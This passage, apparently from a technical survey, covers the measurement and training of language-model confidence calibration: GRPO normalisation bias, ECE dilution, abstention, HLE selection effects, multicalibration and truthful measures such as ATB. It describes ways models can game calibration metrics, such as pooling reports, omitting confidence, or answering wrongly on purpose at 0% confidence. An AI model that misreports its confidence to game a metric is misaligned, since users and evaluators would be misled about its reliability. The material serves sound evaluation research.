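| PPO | 0.005 | 0.038 |

After GRPO training on the artificial questions, the reported value for every category was either 0.01 or 0.99, the lowest and highest possible. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this gives an ECE of about 0.24, close to the measured 0.239. The first and second rows differ only in the division, so the division caused nearly all of the error.

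Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaBet*, extend the analysis to events with more than two possible outcomes. In large groups, the division has the same effect as replacing the true probability of each outcome with

true probability of the outcome / standard deviation of the rewards under that outcome

rescaled so that the results add up to 1. In the example, the standard deviations are 0.025 if the event happens and 0.075 if it doesn't. The two ratios are 28 and 4, so the model is effectively learning to report 28/32 = 0.875 instead of 0.7. This target moves as the model's reports change. With two outcomes and the Brier score, it stays above the reports whenever the event is more likely than not, so the reports can keep rising towards 1. With more outcomes, the division can also make forecasts too cautious, or shift probability from one outcome to another.

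Ye and colleagues tested this on a model that searches news articles and forecasts real events. They trained it with the Brier score and with the logarithmic score, each with and without the division. With either reward, the division made both scores worse, mostly by worsening calibration rather than resolution. The forecasts became too extreme, but the outcome the model rated most likely was correct about as often as before, so tracking accuracy alone would not have revealed the problem.

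When a model reports confidence in its own answers, outcomes can differ within a group, but dividing by the group's standard deviation can still favour overconfidence. Suppose a model gets a question right 90% of the time, and reports 0.9 in four of eight rollouts and 1 in the other four. If the reward is correctness minus the Brier score, a right answer earns 0.99 with a report of 0.9 and 1.00 with a report of 1. All eight answers are right in about 43% of groups, and in those groups the division turns the 0.01 difference in reward into a difference of 2 in advantage. If one answer is wrong, reporting 1 for it instead of 0.9 lowers its reward by 0.19, but the standard deviation is then about 0.63, so its advantage falls by only about 0.3. Reporting 1 therefore earns a higher advantage on average than reporting 0.9.

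SAVOR includes the division. Zhang and colleagues omit it, as do Tan and colleagues in their comparison of calibration rewards. Without the division, subtracting the group mean only scales the expected update by (K − 1)/K, so a strictly proper score still favours the honest report.

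## How the choice of questions changes the calibration figure

Two evaluators can get very different calibration figures for the same model by asking it different questions. ECE is an average over a set, so adding, removing or reweighting questions can change it. Someone judging a low ECE therefore needs to know which questions are in the set and who chose them.

### Dilution and cancellation

Suppose a model reports 0.8 on 100 hard questions and gets half of them right, for an ECE of 0.30. An evaluator then adds 900 easy questions, on which the model reports 0.99 and is right 99% of the time. The easy questions add no error, because their surplus is 900 × 0.99 − 891 = 0. The total error therefore stays at 30 while the number of reports grows to 1,000, and the ECE falls to 0.03. Another 2,000 easy questions would lower it to 0.01. A user with a hard question still gets a report of 0.8 for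 an answer that is right half the time.

Errors can also cancel, as in the earlier example of two populations in which every report was 0.8. If a model reports 0.8 on 50 law questions and gets 60% right, and reports 0.8 on 50 arithmetic questions and gets them all right, the ECE of the whole set is 0, although each half is off by 0.2. The result depends on the mix of questions. With 80 law questions and 20 arithmetic questions, 68% of the answers would be right and the ECE would be 0.12. Narrower bins wouldn't help, because every report is exactly 0.8, but computing the ECE separately for each subject would show both errors.

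Forecasters have also worried about dilution. A team that writes its own questions can fill its record with easy ones, so its reputation for calibration may not carry over to the questions its clients care about. In online discussions, some forecasters have suggested that an outsider should choose the questions, for instance by picking at random from questions raised in newspaper articles. Others doubt that the large forecasting platforms choose easy questions on purpose.

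A question set can be lopsided without anyone intending it. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) examines ForecastBench, a benchmark for AI forecasters. Of the 6,402 questions the paper lists, 3,220 come from a single database of armed conflicts, so half of any overall figure would reflect one narrow kind of forecast.

### Skipped questions and missing reports

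Like the evaluator, a forecaster can change the set of predictions by choosing which questions to answer, and a model can change it by abstaining or leaving out its confidence.

Suppose a model reports 0.9 confidence on 60 questions and gets 54 right, and reports 0.8 on another 40 and gets 20 right. Its ECE is 0.12. If it declines to answer those 40, the ECE of the remaining answers is 0. Declining may well be better for the user, but the ECE then covers only 60% of the questions. The ECE also falls to 0 if the model answers all 100 but omits its confidence on the 40, and the evaluator drops those responses.

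A model can still lower its calibration error by abstaining if each abstention counts as a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. The confidence matches the outcome, so the abstention adds no error and brings down the average over all the questions. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) describes an extreme case, a model that is always wrong and always reports 0% confidence. Its calibration error is zero, and it could achieve this by answering wrongly on purpose. An evaluator therefore has to count abstentions separately and report accuracy over all the questions.

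Average Brier scores also reward skipping some questions. In a post about forecasting tournaments, Nuño Sempere and a co-author advise a forecaster whose average Brier score is b² to skip any question with a probability between b and 1 − b, even if they know the probability exactly. Skipping those questions does help, but the range is too narrow. An honest forecast of p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), so it is expected to worsen the average whenever p(1 − p) is above b². If the forecaster's average is 0.09, b is 0.3, and they would skip questions between 30% and 70% under the post's rule. Under the exact rule, they would skip everything between 10% and 90%.

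The post suggests requiring a forecast on every question, or filling each gap with the community's median forecast. In the comments, a developer of forecasting platforms defends a third method, scoring each forecast relative to the crowd's. Skipping a question then earns zero, the same as copying the crowd, so easy questions offer no advantage. One reply points out that this gives forecasters little reason to correct small errors about rare disasters. If the crowd gives a dam a 3% chance of failing and the right figure is close to 0%, correcting the forecast improves the Brier score by only 0.0009 when the dam holds.

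A simple rule for language models is to assign a Brier penalty of 0.25 to every missing report. An honest report of confidence p has an expected penalty of p(1 − p), which is never above 0.25, so a model can't expect to gain by leaving one out. The rule that ffrench-Constant and colleagues use is slightly more lenient. It replaces the response with a random guess at 25% confidence, which has an expected penalty of 0.1875. A model with a 50% chance of being right expects a penalty of 0.25 from an honest report, so it could improve its Brier score by omitting its confidence, though this would lower its accuracy.

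### Selecting questions by their outcomes

Dropping questions based on their outcomes is a more serious problem, because it can make even honest reports look miscalibrated. Some training pipelines drop prompts that the model solves in all or none of its rollouts, because these groups of rollouts contribute nothing when the reward is for correctness alone. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of solving a prompt and honestly reports 0.9. In groups of eight rollouts, all eight are right about 43% of the time. If the trainer drops those groups, only 82% of the remaining answers are right.

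The honest report now looks overconfident by 0.08, and the average Brier reward on the remaining groups is highest for a report of 0.82 rather than 0.9. For a prompt with a 10% chance of success, the report with the highest average reward rises to 0.18. The trainer can avoid this bias by choosing the prompts with a separate, earlier set of rollouts, so that the new outcomes don't affect which groups stay. This still removes many of the prompts on which very high or very low confidence would be right, so the calibration figure for the remaining prompts is weak evidence about calibration in those cases.

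Forecasting benchmarks can have the same flaw. Halawi and colleagues' 2024 set contains questions resolved between June 2023 and January 2024, and Paleka and colleagues found that it includes questions like whether Sudan would have a civil war before 2036. That question could be resolved by early 2024 only if a war had already begun. Otherwise it would still have been open and left out of the set. At least 3.8% of the set's questions were resolved early in this way. A forecaster who gave each such event an honest 20% chance would look badly underconfident, because the set includes only the ones that happened. Paleka and colleagues recommend using only questions for which every possible answer could be verified by the time of the evaluation.

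### Higher accuracy with the same confidence

ECE can also fall because a model becomes more accurate, even if its confidence is no more informative. If a model always reports confidence c and its accuracy a is lower, its ECE is c − a. A model that reports 0.98 for every answer, right or wrong, has an ECE of 0.48 at 50% accuracy and 0.08 at 90%.

Ma and colleagues warn that ECE may fall trivially in this way during reinforcement learning, and their results include an example. Training Qwen3-8B for correctness alone raised its average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 46.4% to 57.4%. The ECE of its stated confidence fell from 0.435 to 0.372, which looks like an improvement in calibration. But its AUROC, which measures how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, fell from 0.609 to 0.532, where 0.5 is no better than chance.

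They also computed confidence from token probabilities. With this method, ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248, while a measure restricted to overconfident bins rose from 0.312 to 0.362. By the paper's formula, the second measure is part of ECE and can't exceed it, so the researchers must have calculated it differently. They may have divided by the number of answers in overconfident bins instead of the number of all answers. The rise is therefore weaker evidence than the fall in AUROC.

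The same effect appears when a model is tested on easy and hard questions. In *How Calibrated Are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini?*, Han, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the same procedure to test four reasoning models on GSM8K, which contains simple mathematics problems, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which contains 2,500 difficult academic questions. The errors below are root-mean-square (RMS) calibration errors, in percentage points. RMS calibration error is the square root of the average squared gap across bins, so it is at least as large as ECE with the same bins.

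| Model | HLE accuracy | HLE calibration error | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 20.3% | 34 | 96.7% | 24 |
| o4-mini | 18.1% | 57 | 96.9% | 3 |
| o3-mini | 13.4% | 80 | 96.2% | 4 |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 96.4% | 4 |

o3 has the lowest error on HLE and by far the highest on GSM8K. The other models reported high confidence on both benchmarks, which was nearly right for the easy questions and badly wrong for the hard ones. o3's average confidence was lower on both, at 55% on HLE and 84% on GSM8K. An evaluator who used only one benchmark would call o3 either the best calibrated of the four or the worst.

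Han and colleagues also replaced each model's confidence on HLE with random numbers between 0 and 100. The calibration error was then 36 for o3, about the same as with its own reports, and 45 for o1, far below the 83 with its own reports. So o3's low error on HLE is not good evidence that its reports distinguished its right answers from its wrong ones. Asking for an explanation of the confidence score also lowered o3's error on GSM8K from 24 to 9, although o3 never gave the explanation.

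### A benchmark selected for failure

HLE is hard because its organisers selected questions that AI models got wrong. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) attributes low scores partly to this design. An exact-answer question reached human reviewers only if several leading models failed it, and a multiple-choice question only if they did no better than chance. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed this test, according to Scale Labs' current leaderboard, *Humanity's Last Exam*.

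Selecting questions that a model got wrong can make a perfectly calibrated model look badly calibrated. Suppose a model reports 0.7 confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 700 right. An evaluator then retests it on only the 300 it got wrong. If the model gives the same answers with the same confidence, its accuracy is 0 and its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.7.

Later models were not used to select the questions, so the effect on them is milder. But the questions that earlier models got wrong probably include many that look easier than they are. Confidence that is right for ordinary questions that look similar will then be too high on HLE.

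The worst results are still a serious problem, even allowing for how the questions were selected. On HLE, o1 reported an average confidence of 93% and got 8% right, so someone relying on it for difficult expert questions would have been badly misled. HLE is a reasonable test of overconfidence on such questions, but it can't show how well calibrated a model is on the questions most people ask.

Calibration errors on the leaderboard have fallen as models have improved. The 22 entries with accuracy below 10% have errors between 69 and 89. The six entries above 40% accuracy that list an error range from 20 to 51, and the most accurate, at 54.8%, has an error of 39. Part of this fall is arithmetic, because a model with 5% accuracy can be overconfident by up to 95 points on average, while one with 54.8% accuracy can be overconfident by at most 45.2.

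Accuracy doesn't fully explain calibration error, though. Two entries with accuracies of 46.50% and 46.44% have calibration errors of 20 and 51. Since they answered about the same share of the same questions correctly, the difference must come mostly from the confidence they reported. Comparing these two is a much better way to learn about confidence than comparing either with a model that gets 5% right.

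The exam's questions have also changed, so calibration errors from different versions are not comparable. In September 2026, the organisers released a version of HLE-Rolling, an updated fork of the exam, that replaced some easy questions with harder ones. If an overconfident model reports 0.9 on every question, replacing a tenth of the questions, all of which it got right, with ones it gets wrong raises its ECE by 0.10. The organisers also released HLE-Diamond, a refined subset of 1,000 questions, on which Claude Fable 5.2 gets 80.2% right.

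Some of the measured overconfidence comes from wrong answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed HLE physics questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Suppose a model reports 0.8 confidence on every question and 80% of its answers are correct, but 16% of the keys are wrong. If its answers never match a wrong key, the evaluator will mark 67% of them correct, and the model will appear overconfident by 0.13.

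Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked all 2,500 questions. They accepted 668 unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. The revisions lowered GPT-5.2's calibration error on the text-only questions from 45 to 36. On the ones where they had changed the question or the answer, its accuracy rose from 14% to 52% and its calibration error fell from 63 to 28. We would expect two changes of such similar size if the model's confidence had stayed about the same while more of its answers counted as correct.

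These figures may overstate the effect of wrong keys. Zhai and colleagues found suspicious questions partly through repeated attempts by AI models, and models also suggested some of the corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but the process could still have favoured questions where the models disagreed with the original key.

HLE's calibration error also affects a safety ranking. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* describes a Risk Index that averages six tests, one of which is miscalibration on HLE. If the error enters the average unscaled, a 30-point fall in the error lowers a model's risk score by 5 points. A model's score could fall this much because it answered more hard questions correctly, even if it were no better at recognising its mistakes.

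### What a proper score fixes

The average Brier score also depends on the questions. In the dilution example, it is 0.34 on the hard questions but falls to about 0.043 when the evaluator adds the easy ones. So a Brier score of 0.043 on one set of questions can't be compared with 0.10 on a different set.

Even within a single set, the mix of questions determines which skills affect the average score most. Paleka and colleagues consider 50 questions with a base rate of 50% and 50 about rare events with a base rate of 5%. Someone who always reports the base rates gets a Brier score of 0.25 on the first kind and 0.0475 on the second. A forecaster who also predicts every rare event perfectly lowers the overall average to 0.125. One who instead improves from 0.25 to 0.15 on the other questions, with no skill on rare events, lowers it to about 0.10. The average therefore favours the second forecaster,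 even if the rare events are the ones that matter.

On any fixed set of questions, honest reports have the lowest expected Brier score, however the evaluator weights them. The evaluator can therefore fairly compare two forecasters who answer the same questions, even if the result doesn't carry over to another set.

The Brier score also penalises overconfidence and underconfidence that cancel out in ECE. For the law and arithmetic questions, reporting 0.8 throughout gives an average score of 0.16, while reporting 0.6 for law and 1 for arithmetic gives 0.12.

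Errors in the outcomes are harder to deal with, because under a proper score a forecaster does best to report the probability of being marked correct, which may differ from the probability of being correct. If the evaluator reverses 5% of outcomes at random, a forecaster who is 99% sure does best to report 0.99 × 0.95 + 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.941. Paleka and colleagues cite a similar error rate, 1% to 5%, for questions that an automated search system resolved.

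### Checking calibration within groups

An evaluator can prevent much of this by fixing the questions, their weights and the treatment of missing answers before running the model. The evaluator can then compute calibration separately by subject and difficulty. Difficulty has to be measured independently of the model's own results, using something such as human ratings or the success rates of other models. If an evaluator calls a question hard because this model got it wrong, even honest reports will look overconfident on the hard questions and underconfident on the easy ones.

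Checking calibration one subject or language at a time can still miss errors. Suppose a model reports 0.8 on equal numbers of four kinds of question.

| Share correct | English | Spanish | Both languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 100% | 60% | 80% |
| Law | 60% | 100% | 80% |
| Both subjects | 80% | 80% | 80% |

The model is perfectly calibrated in each subject and in each language, but its reports are off by 0.2 in every combination of the two. Multicalibration is a stricter requirement that can catch this. It requires reports to be calibrated within every group in a chosen collection, and the groups may overlap. A Spanish question about medicine could count towards the Spanish group, the medicine group and the group for their combination. One common definition of the error is

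multicalibration error = largest value, over all groups, of (group's share of the questions) × (ECE within the group)

Each combination in the table has a quarter of the questions and an ECE of 0.2. The multicalibration error is therefore 0.05, even though the overall ECE is 0.

This definition reveals cancellation better than dilution. In the first example, the hard questions make up a tenth of the set and have an ECE of 0.30, so they contribute 0.03, the same as the diluted ECE. A group with 1% of the questions cannot contribute more than 0.01, even if all its reports are 1 and all its answers are wrong. An evaluator who cares about small groups should therefore also look at each group's ECE before it is multiplied by the group's share of the questions.

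Multicalibration also takes more data. To get ordinary calibration error below ε, a learner can estimate the base rate and report it every time, which takes roughly 1/ε² examples. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) proves a lower bound for multicalibration using difficult cases with about 1/ε kinds of input. Estimating the success rate of each kind to within ε takes about 1/ε² examples, so the total is around 1/ε³, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. For an error of 0.05, multicalibration needs 8,000 examples instead of 400, and for 0.01, a million instead of 10,000.

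A learner needs this many examples even though the number of groups in these cases grows only like a power of log(1/ε). *Sample Complexity of Multicalibration for Multilevel Properties* (2026) extends the bound to more complicated predictions with k levels, for which a learner needs at least about 1/ε^(k+2) examples. These are worst cases, so a model that gives only a few different reports on a few kinds of question may need much less data.

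Checking whether an existing model is multicalibrated takes a lot of data, as training one does. In a group where the model is right 70% of the time, one bin needs about 340 answers to reduce the chance error to about 0.02. Ten equally full bins with similar success rates would need about 3,400 answers for each group. The number of groups can also grow quickly, because an evaluator can require each feature to be present, require it to be absent, or ignore it. Ten yes-or-no features therefore give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible groups.

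When questions are split into many groups, some groups will look miscalibrated by chance. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model reports 0.8 on every question in 100 separate groups of 100 questions. The share correct in a group has a standard deviation of 0.04, and the worst group will typically be off by about 0.11. An evaluator who finds such a group should test the model on new questions of the same kind before concluding that it is miscalibrated on them.

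A model that passes every test may still be miscalibrated in a group that nobody checked. As with ordinary calibration, its reports may also leave out information available to the model, since a model that reported its average success rate for each combination of subject and language would be perfectly multicalibrated for those groups.

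## Choosing and reporting a calibration measure for evaluation

An evaluator may still want a single number to measure the calibration of a whole set of reports, for instance to audit a model after training. Pooled reports can get a better ECE than honest ones, as in the earlier two-event example, but a small change to the formula fixes this.

### Squaring the surplus

Take two reports, r₁ and r₂, in a fixed bin, for independent events with true probabilities p₁ and p₂. The bin surplus is r₁ + r₂ − y₁ − y₂. The expected square of any quantity is its squared mean plus its variance, and the variances of independent outcomes add up, so

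expected squared surplus = (r₁ + r₂ − p₁ − p₂)² + p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)

Only the first term depends on the reports, and honest reports make it zero.

The forecaster also gains nothing by changing which reports share a bin. If the true probabilities are 0.25 and 0.75, honest reports in separate bins have expected squared surpluses of 0.1875 each, or 0.375 in total. Reporting 0.5 for both events puts them in one bin, where the expected squared surplus is also 0.375. Under ECE, the same change halved the expected error. The expected square of a bin's chance surplus grows in proportion to the number of reports, so merging bins leaves the total unchanged. The typical absolute surplus grows only with the square root of that number, so merging bins reduces the total that ECE uses.

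Hartline and colleagues turn this into a family of measures:

measure = (1/N²) × sum over bins of (bin surplus)²

The evaluator may choose the bins at random or by looking at the reports, but not by looking at the outcomes. The lemma behind the family is

expected measure = (the same measure with true probabilities in place of outcomes) + (1/N²) × sum of p(1 − p) over all events

We can prove this by applying the two-report calculation to every bin. Each event is in exactly one bin, so the variances add up to the same total however the evaluator draws the bins. The other term is a sum of squares, which is zero when the reports are honest, so no other reports can have a lower expected value.

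Ordinary squared binned ECE fails this test because of how it weights bins. It squares the gap in each bin and weights it by bin size, which is the same as dividing the squared surplus by N times the number of reports in the bin. For an honest forecaster, a bin's expected contribution is then the average of p(1 − p) in that bin, divided by N, regardless of how many reports the bin holds. Every occupied bin adds a similar amount of chance error, so a forecaster can reduce the error by using fewer bins. In the two-event example, honest reports have an expected squared ECE of 0.1875, and reporting 0.5 twice lowers it to about 0.094.

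Putting an equal number of reports in each bin solves this. The evaluator sorts the reports, breaks ties at random and cuts the list into equal parts, so every bin has the same weight. Hartline and colleagues suggest about N^(1/3) bins for N questions, which is ten for 1,000 questions. In the earlier example with true probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, honest reports then have an expected squared error of 0.0024, and constant reports of 0.5 have 0.0025. With ten bins of equal width, the constant reports had half the expected ECE of the honest ones.

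### Averaged two-bin calibration error

The main measure that Hartline and colleagues propose avoids choosing a number of bins. Averaged two-bin calibration error (ATB) picks a threshold q at random between 0 and 1 and splits the reports there:

ATB = average over q of [ (surplus of reports below q)² + (surplus of reports at or above q)² ] / N²

For the eight answers from the first worked example, the surplus was 1.4 at a confidence of 0.6 and 0.2 at 0.8.

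| Threshold q | Probability | Sum of squared surpluses |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6² = 2.56 |
| Above 0.6, up to 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.4² + 0.2² = 2.00 |
| Above 0.8 | 0.2 | 1.6² = 2.56 |

The average is 2.448, so ATB = 2.448 / 64 = 0.038. A perfectly calibrated model with the same reports would have an expected ATB of (4 × 0.16 + 4 × 0.24) / 64 = 0.025 from chance alone. As with ECE, eight answers give little evidence of whether this model is miscalibrated.

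ATB also avoids the sudden jumps of ECE. In the earlier example, changing the reports from 0.5 to 0.499 and 0.501 raised ECE from zero to 0.499. The same change raises ATB to only 0.00025, because a random threshold rarely falls between the two values.

ATB is in squared units, so an evaluator may prefer to report its square root, which is 0.196 for the eight answers. But the lemma concerns the expected value of ATB itself and doesn't apply to an average of square roots.

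On a fixed set of questions, pooled reports can tie with honest ones, as reporting 0.5 twice did above. Honest reports do better if the evaluator draws the questions at random. Suppose each of two questions is equally likely to have a true probability of 0.25 or 0.75. A forecaster who always reports 0.5 has an expected ATB of 0.125, compared with 0.094 for an honest forecaster. In general, the expected ATB of a calibrated policy is its expected Brier score divided by N, so honest reports do better for the same reason they do under the Brier score.

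This advantage is too small to see in one evaluation. For a set of 1,000 questions of the three kinds, which a model gets right with probability 0.9, 0.7 and 0.2, the expected ATB is 0.00015 for honest reports and 0.00024 for a constant 0.6. The constant's ATB varies between samples with a standard deviation of about 0.00034. So ATB is a poor way to detect pooling, even though it doesn't reward it.

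The proof also assumes that outcomes are independent, and evaluators of language models often violate this assumption by sampling several responses to one question. Suppose a model gives the same answer twice and assigns it a 50% chance of being right, so the two outcomes are always equal. Honest reports of 0.5 give an expected ATB of 0.25, but reports of 0.21 and 0.79 give about 0.20. Using one response per question avoids this particular incentive to misreport.

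### When the model chooses the answer

So far the evaluator has chosen the events. A language model that reports confidence in its own answer also chooses the event, so it can lower the sum of variances by choosing an event with a predictable outcome. If its best answer has a 60% chance of being right, giving that answer with an honest report adds 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 to the sum, while giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, with a report of 0, adds nothing.

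Lu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction*, close the loophole for classifiers, whose confidence is the probability they give to their top class. They add 1/N times the error rate to the squared measure. An honest report on an answer with chance q of being right then costs

q(1 − q) + (1 − q) = 1 − q²

before the division by N². This is 0.64 for the answer with a 60% chance and 1 for the deliberate mistake, so the best policy is to give the likeliest answer and report its true probability. RLCR, which rewards correctness minus the Brier score, makes the same trade-off, since an honest report has an expected reward of q − q(1 − q) = q².

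The paper also covers predictions over many classes, where the evaluator can apply the squared measure to each class's reported probability and average the results. More generally, the lemma works for any quantity that is an average over possible outcomes, because squared errors still split into a bias and a variance.

### Rankings that survive a change of bins

Lu and colleagues then tested whether truthful measures give steadier rankings. They trained nine image classifiers to sort small pictures into 100 classes and saved versions of each throughout training. They used separate images to correct each version's overall confidence, then measured its calibration on 5,000 test images.

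With the usual confidence errors, more accurate versions of a classifier looked better calibrated with some numbers of bins and worse calibrated with others. With the truthful measures, lower classification error went with lower calibration error across the bin counts tested, which ranged from 5 to 2,000 in the main comparison.

The lemma explains the stability. For a perfectly calibrated classifier, only the variance term remains, and the bins don't affect it. But this also makes the result less impressive as a test of calibration, because the truthful measure ranks nearly calibrated classifiers by something close to their Brier scores, which don't depend on bins.

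If a real calibration gap remains, the number of bins matters again. Multiplying the measure by N puts its variance part on the scale of a Brier score. On that scale, overconfidence of 0.02 on all 5,000 images adds 0.4 with five equal bins, but only 0.001 with 2,000. A gap of two percentage points could therefore overturn a ranking. Lu and colleagues limit their guarantee to gaps that are small compared with the differences in score, and warn that language models may not meet this condition after instruction tuning or reinforcement learning.

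### Forecasts made in sequence

The measures above assume that the forecaster gives every report before seeing any outcome, as in most benchmarks for language models. The guarantees are weaker for an agent that forecasts news events week after week and learns how earlier ones turned out, because it can also offset past errors with later reports.

Haghtalab and colleagues start from smooth calibration error, which uses gradually changing weights instead of bins. Their subsampled version flips a fair coin for each forecast, keeps only the forecasts whose coin lands heads, computes the smooth error on those, and averages the result over all possible outcomes of the flips.

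In the earlier blocks of three events, the strategic forecaster kept the surplus at 0.5 equal to zero by pairing each coin flip with an event whose outcome was certain. Subsampling stops these pairs from cancelling reliably, because the evaluator often keeps one event of a pair and drops the other. Over 300 steps, the strategic and honest forecasters then both have a surplus at 0.5 with variance 12.5 and an expected error of about 2.8. In general, the honest forecaster's expected error is at most a constant times the best achievable, though the theorem doesn't specify the constant.

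A low smooth calibration error doesn't guarantee much to someone who acts on the forecasts. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, look for a measure that gives such users a stronger guarantee. Their step calibration error is the largest absolute surplus over all thresholds, where the surplus for each threshold counts only the reports up to it. For the eight answers it is 1.6. If it is small, no user with bounded gains and losses could have done much better by ignoring the forecasts and always acting on the base rate.

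The subsampled form of this measure is truthful up to a constant factor when the events are independent. Qiao and Zhao prove that truthfulness conflicts with two other properties when probabilities can depend on earlier outcomes. If a measure bounds every user's regret and gives an error of order √T to a forecaster who says 50% for T fair coins, then on some other sequence honest reports have an error proportional to T while a strategic forecaster's error is only of order √T. The conflict comes from users who act at a threshold. A user whose threshold is 50% treats 0.499 and 0.501 as opposite advice, so a measure that protects this user can't change smoothly between them.

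The conflict mostly disappears if random noise of size c disturbs each true probability. The honest forecaster's error is then at most the lowest achievable error times a factor of order √log(1/c), plus a term that grows like a power of log(T/c). But the noise has to be in the events or in what the forecaster learns about them, so an evaluator can't get the same result by adding noise to the reports.

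Hartline and colleagues left open whether a sequential measure could be exactly truthful. In *Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (August 2026), Gokul, Hartline and colleagues proved that none can be if its expected error also goes to zero for calibrated forecasts and stays above zero for miscalibrated ones. Suppose ten fair coin flips are followed by ten certain successes. With probability 1 in 1,024, all ten flips come up 0, and the honest record has ten reports of 0.5 for events that all failed. A forecaster who keeps reporting 0.5 through the ten certain successes ends with ten successes in twenty, which looks perfectly calibrated. With long enough sequences of this kind, a measure that ignores the order of events must give the second record a lower error, so the forecaster gains by lying in this rare case. The full proof also covers measures that depend on order.

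The possible gain from lying can be extremely small, however. Gokul and colleagues subtract a threshold from the average smooth calibration error per forecast and count anything below it as zero. An honest forecaster's chance errors almost never exceed the threshold, so there is little to gain by lying to cancel them. Adding the average Brier score with a small weight gives every strategy some penalty, so the gain from lying is also small as a proportion of the total.

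The drawback is that the measure does not detect small errors. With a threshold of T^(−1/4), for example, the average error counts only if it exceeds 0.1 in a sequence of 10,000 forecasts, or 0.03 in a sequence of a million. Subsampling seems more useful for sequences of the length people actually evaluate, even though its constant is unknown.

### Limits shared with ECE

Even a truthful measure assigns no fixed value to a single report. Its guarantee compares a completely honest set with every alternative, and doesn't cover which report is best when the others are wrong. Suppose ten other reports in one wide bin each overstate the chance of success by 0.05, for an expected surplus of 0.5. If an eleventh answer has an 80% chance of being right, the report that minimises the expected squared surplus is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3. A trainer who starts from an overconfident model and rewards each report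 for its effect on ATB would therefore encourage the model to understate some reports to offset overstatement in others.

Easy questions dilute the truthful measures too. In the earlier dilution example, the 100 hard questions alone give an ATB of 0.09, and adding the 900 easy ones lowers it to 0.0009. Its square root falls from 0.30 to 0.03, exactly as ECE did. The evaluator therefore still needs separate figures for each subject and difficulty level.

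### Reporting a calibration result

An evaluator should use a proper score to choose between models, because no calibration measure shows how informative the reports are. Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) do this in *Calibrated Decision Rewards* for language models that judge other models' answers. They publish ECE but state that it "never decides", since a constant prediction can bring it to zero.

One of their tests shows the reason. Three judges estimated whether each of 16,548 steps in mathematical solutions was correct. The ordinary judge is a language model whose estimate comes from the probabilities it gives to possible next tokens. The decision model, from the authors' company FuturixAI, is a version of the same language model with a specially trained output.

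| Judge | Labelled solutions used for calibration | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary judge | 0 | 0.211 | 0.122 | 0.940 |
| Ordinary judge | 100 | 0.015 | 0.058 | 0.940 |
| Judge trained on individual steps | 100 | 0.012 | 0.051 | 0.954 |
| Decision model | 100 | 0.011 | 0.041 | 0.972 |

Calibration removed most of the ordinary judge's ECE without improving its ranking. Once all three judges had the same number of labels, their ECEs were within 0.004 of each other, but their Brier scores still differed clearly.

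AUROC, in the last column, is the chance that a correct answer has a higher report than a wrong one, with ties counting as half. Four of the eight answers are correct and four are wrong, which makes 16 pairs. The correct answer has the higher report in nine pairs and ties in six, so AUROC is (9 + 3) / 16 = 0.75. AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so it can't replace the Brier score.

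Every table of results should also include the constant base-rate predictor, which reports the model's accuracy on the test set, *a*, for every answer. This predictor has an ECE of 0, an AUROC of 0.5 and a Brier score of *a*(1 − *a*). Nobody knows *a* in advance, but this baseline is the simplest check on whether the model's reports carry useful information. For the eight answers, its Brier score is 0.25, the same as that of the model's own reports, even though those reports rank the answers fairly well.

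Finlay and colleagues report ECE, Brier score, AUROC and accuracy together, so anyone can add the baseline. In the table below, CALIBER is their method, in which the model gives two confidences. In CoCA-lite, the model gives one confidence, before its working. GPQA contains difficult science questions, and TriviaQA and SimpleQA test factual knowledge.

| Method, model size and test | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | Constant's Brier score | AUROC |
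|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoCA-lite, 30B, mathematics | 0.828 | 0.023 | 0.143 | 0.142 | 0.508 |
| RLCR, 30B, mathematics | 0.826 | 0.029 | 0.110 | 0.144 | 0.807 |
| CALIBER, 30B, mathematics | 0.817 | 0.022 | 0.115 | 0.150 | 0.797 |
| CALIBER, 7B, GPQA | 0.382 | 0.093 | 0.246 | 0.236 | 0.585 |
| CALIBER, 7B, TriviaQA | 0.630 | 0.082 | 0.173 | 0.233 | 0.809 |
| CALIBER, 7B, SimpleQA | 0.050 | 0.296 | 0.163 | 0.048 | 0.669 |

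On mathematics, CoCA-lite's ECE is almost level with CALIBER's and better than RLCR's. But its Brier score is no better than the constant's, and its AUROC is close to chance. Finlay and colleagues also describe its reports as nearly constant. RLCR has the worst ECE of the three and the best Brier score.

CALIBER compares less well with a constant baseline than with the other methods in the paper. On GPQA, the 7B version has the lowest ECE and Brier score of the seven methods tested, yet always reporting 0.382 would have had a slightly lower Brier score. With only 198 questions, that difference could be chance. The gap on SimpleQA is much too large to be chance. The model is right 5% of the time, and always reporting 5% would have had a Brier score of 0.048 instead of 0.163.

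A calibration error should also be reported with its chance level, meaning how large an error a perfectly calibrated model would show by chance. The evaluator can estimate this by keeping the model's reports, drawing each outcome at random with the reported probability, computing the calibration error, and repeating many times. For the eight answers, the chance level can be calculated exactly, and a perfectly calibrated model with those reports would have an ECE of 0.20 or more about 43% of the time. The same procedure works for ATB.

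An evaluation should also report the bin edges and the number of answers in each bin. Finlay and colleagues omit bins with fewer than ten samples from their calibration graphs. This makes the graphs easier to read, but without the counts a reader can't tell how many answers are missing. They also discard malformed responses before computing the measures, so the table should include the share discarded.

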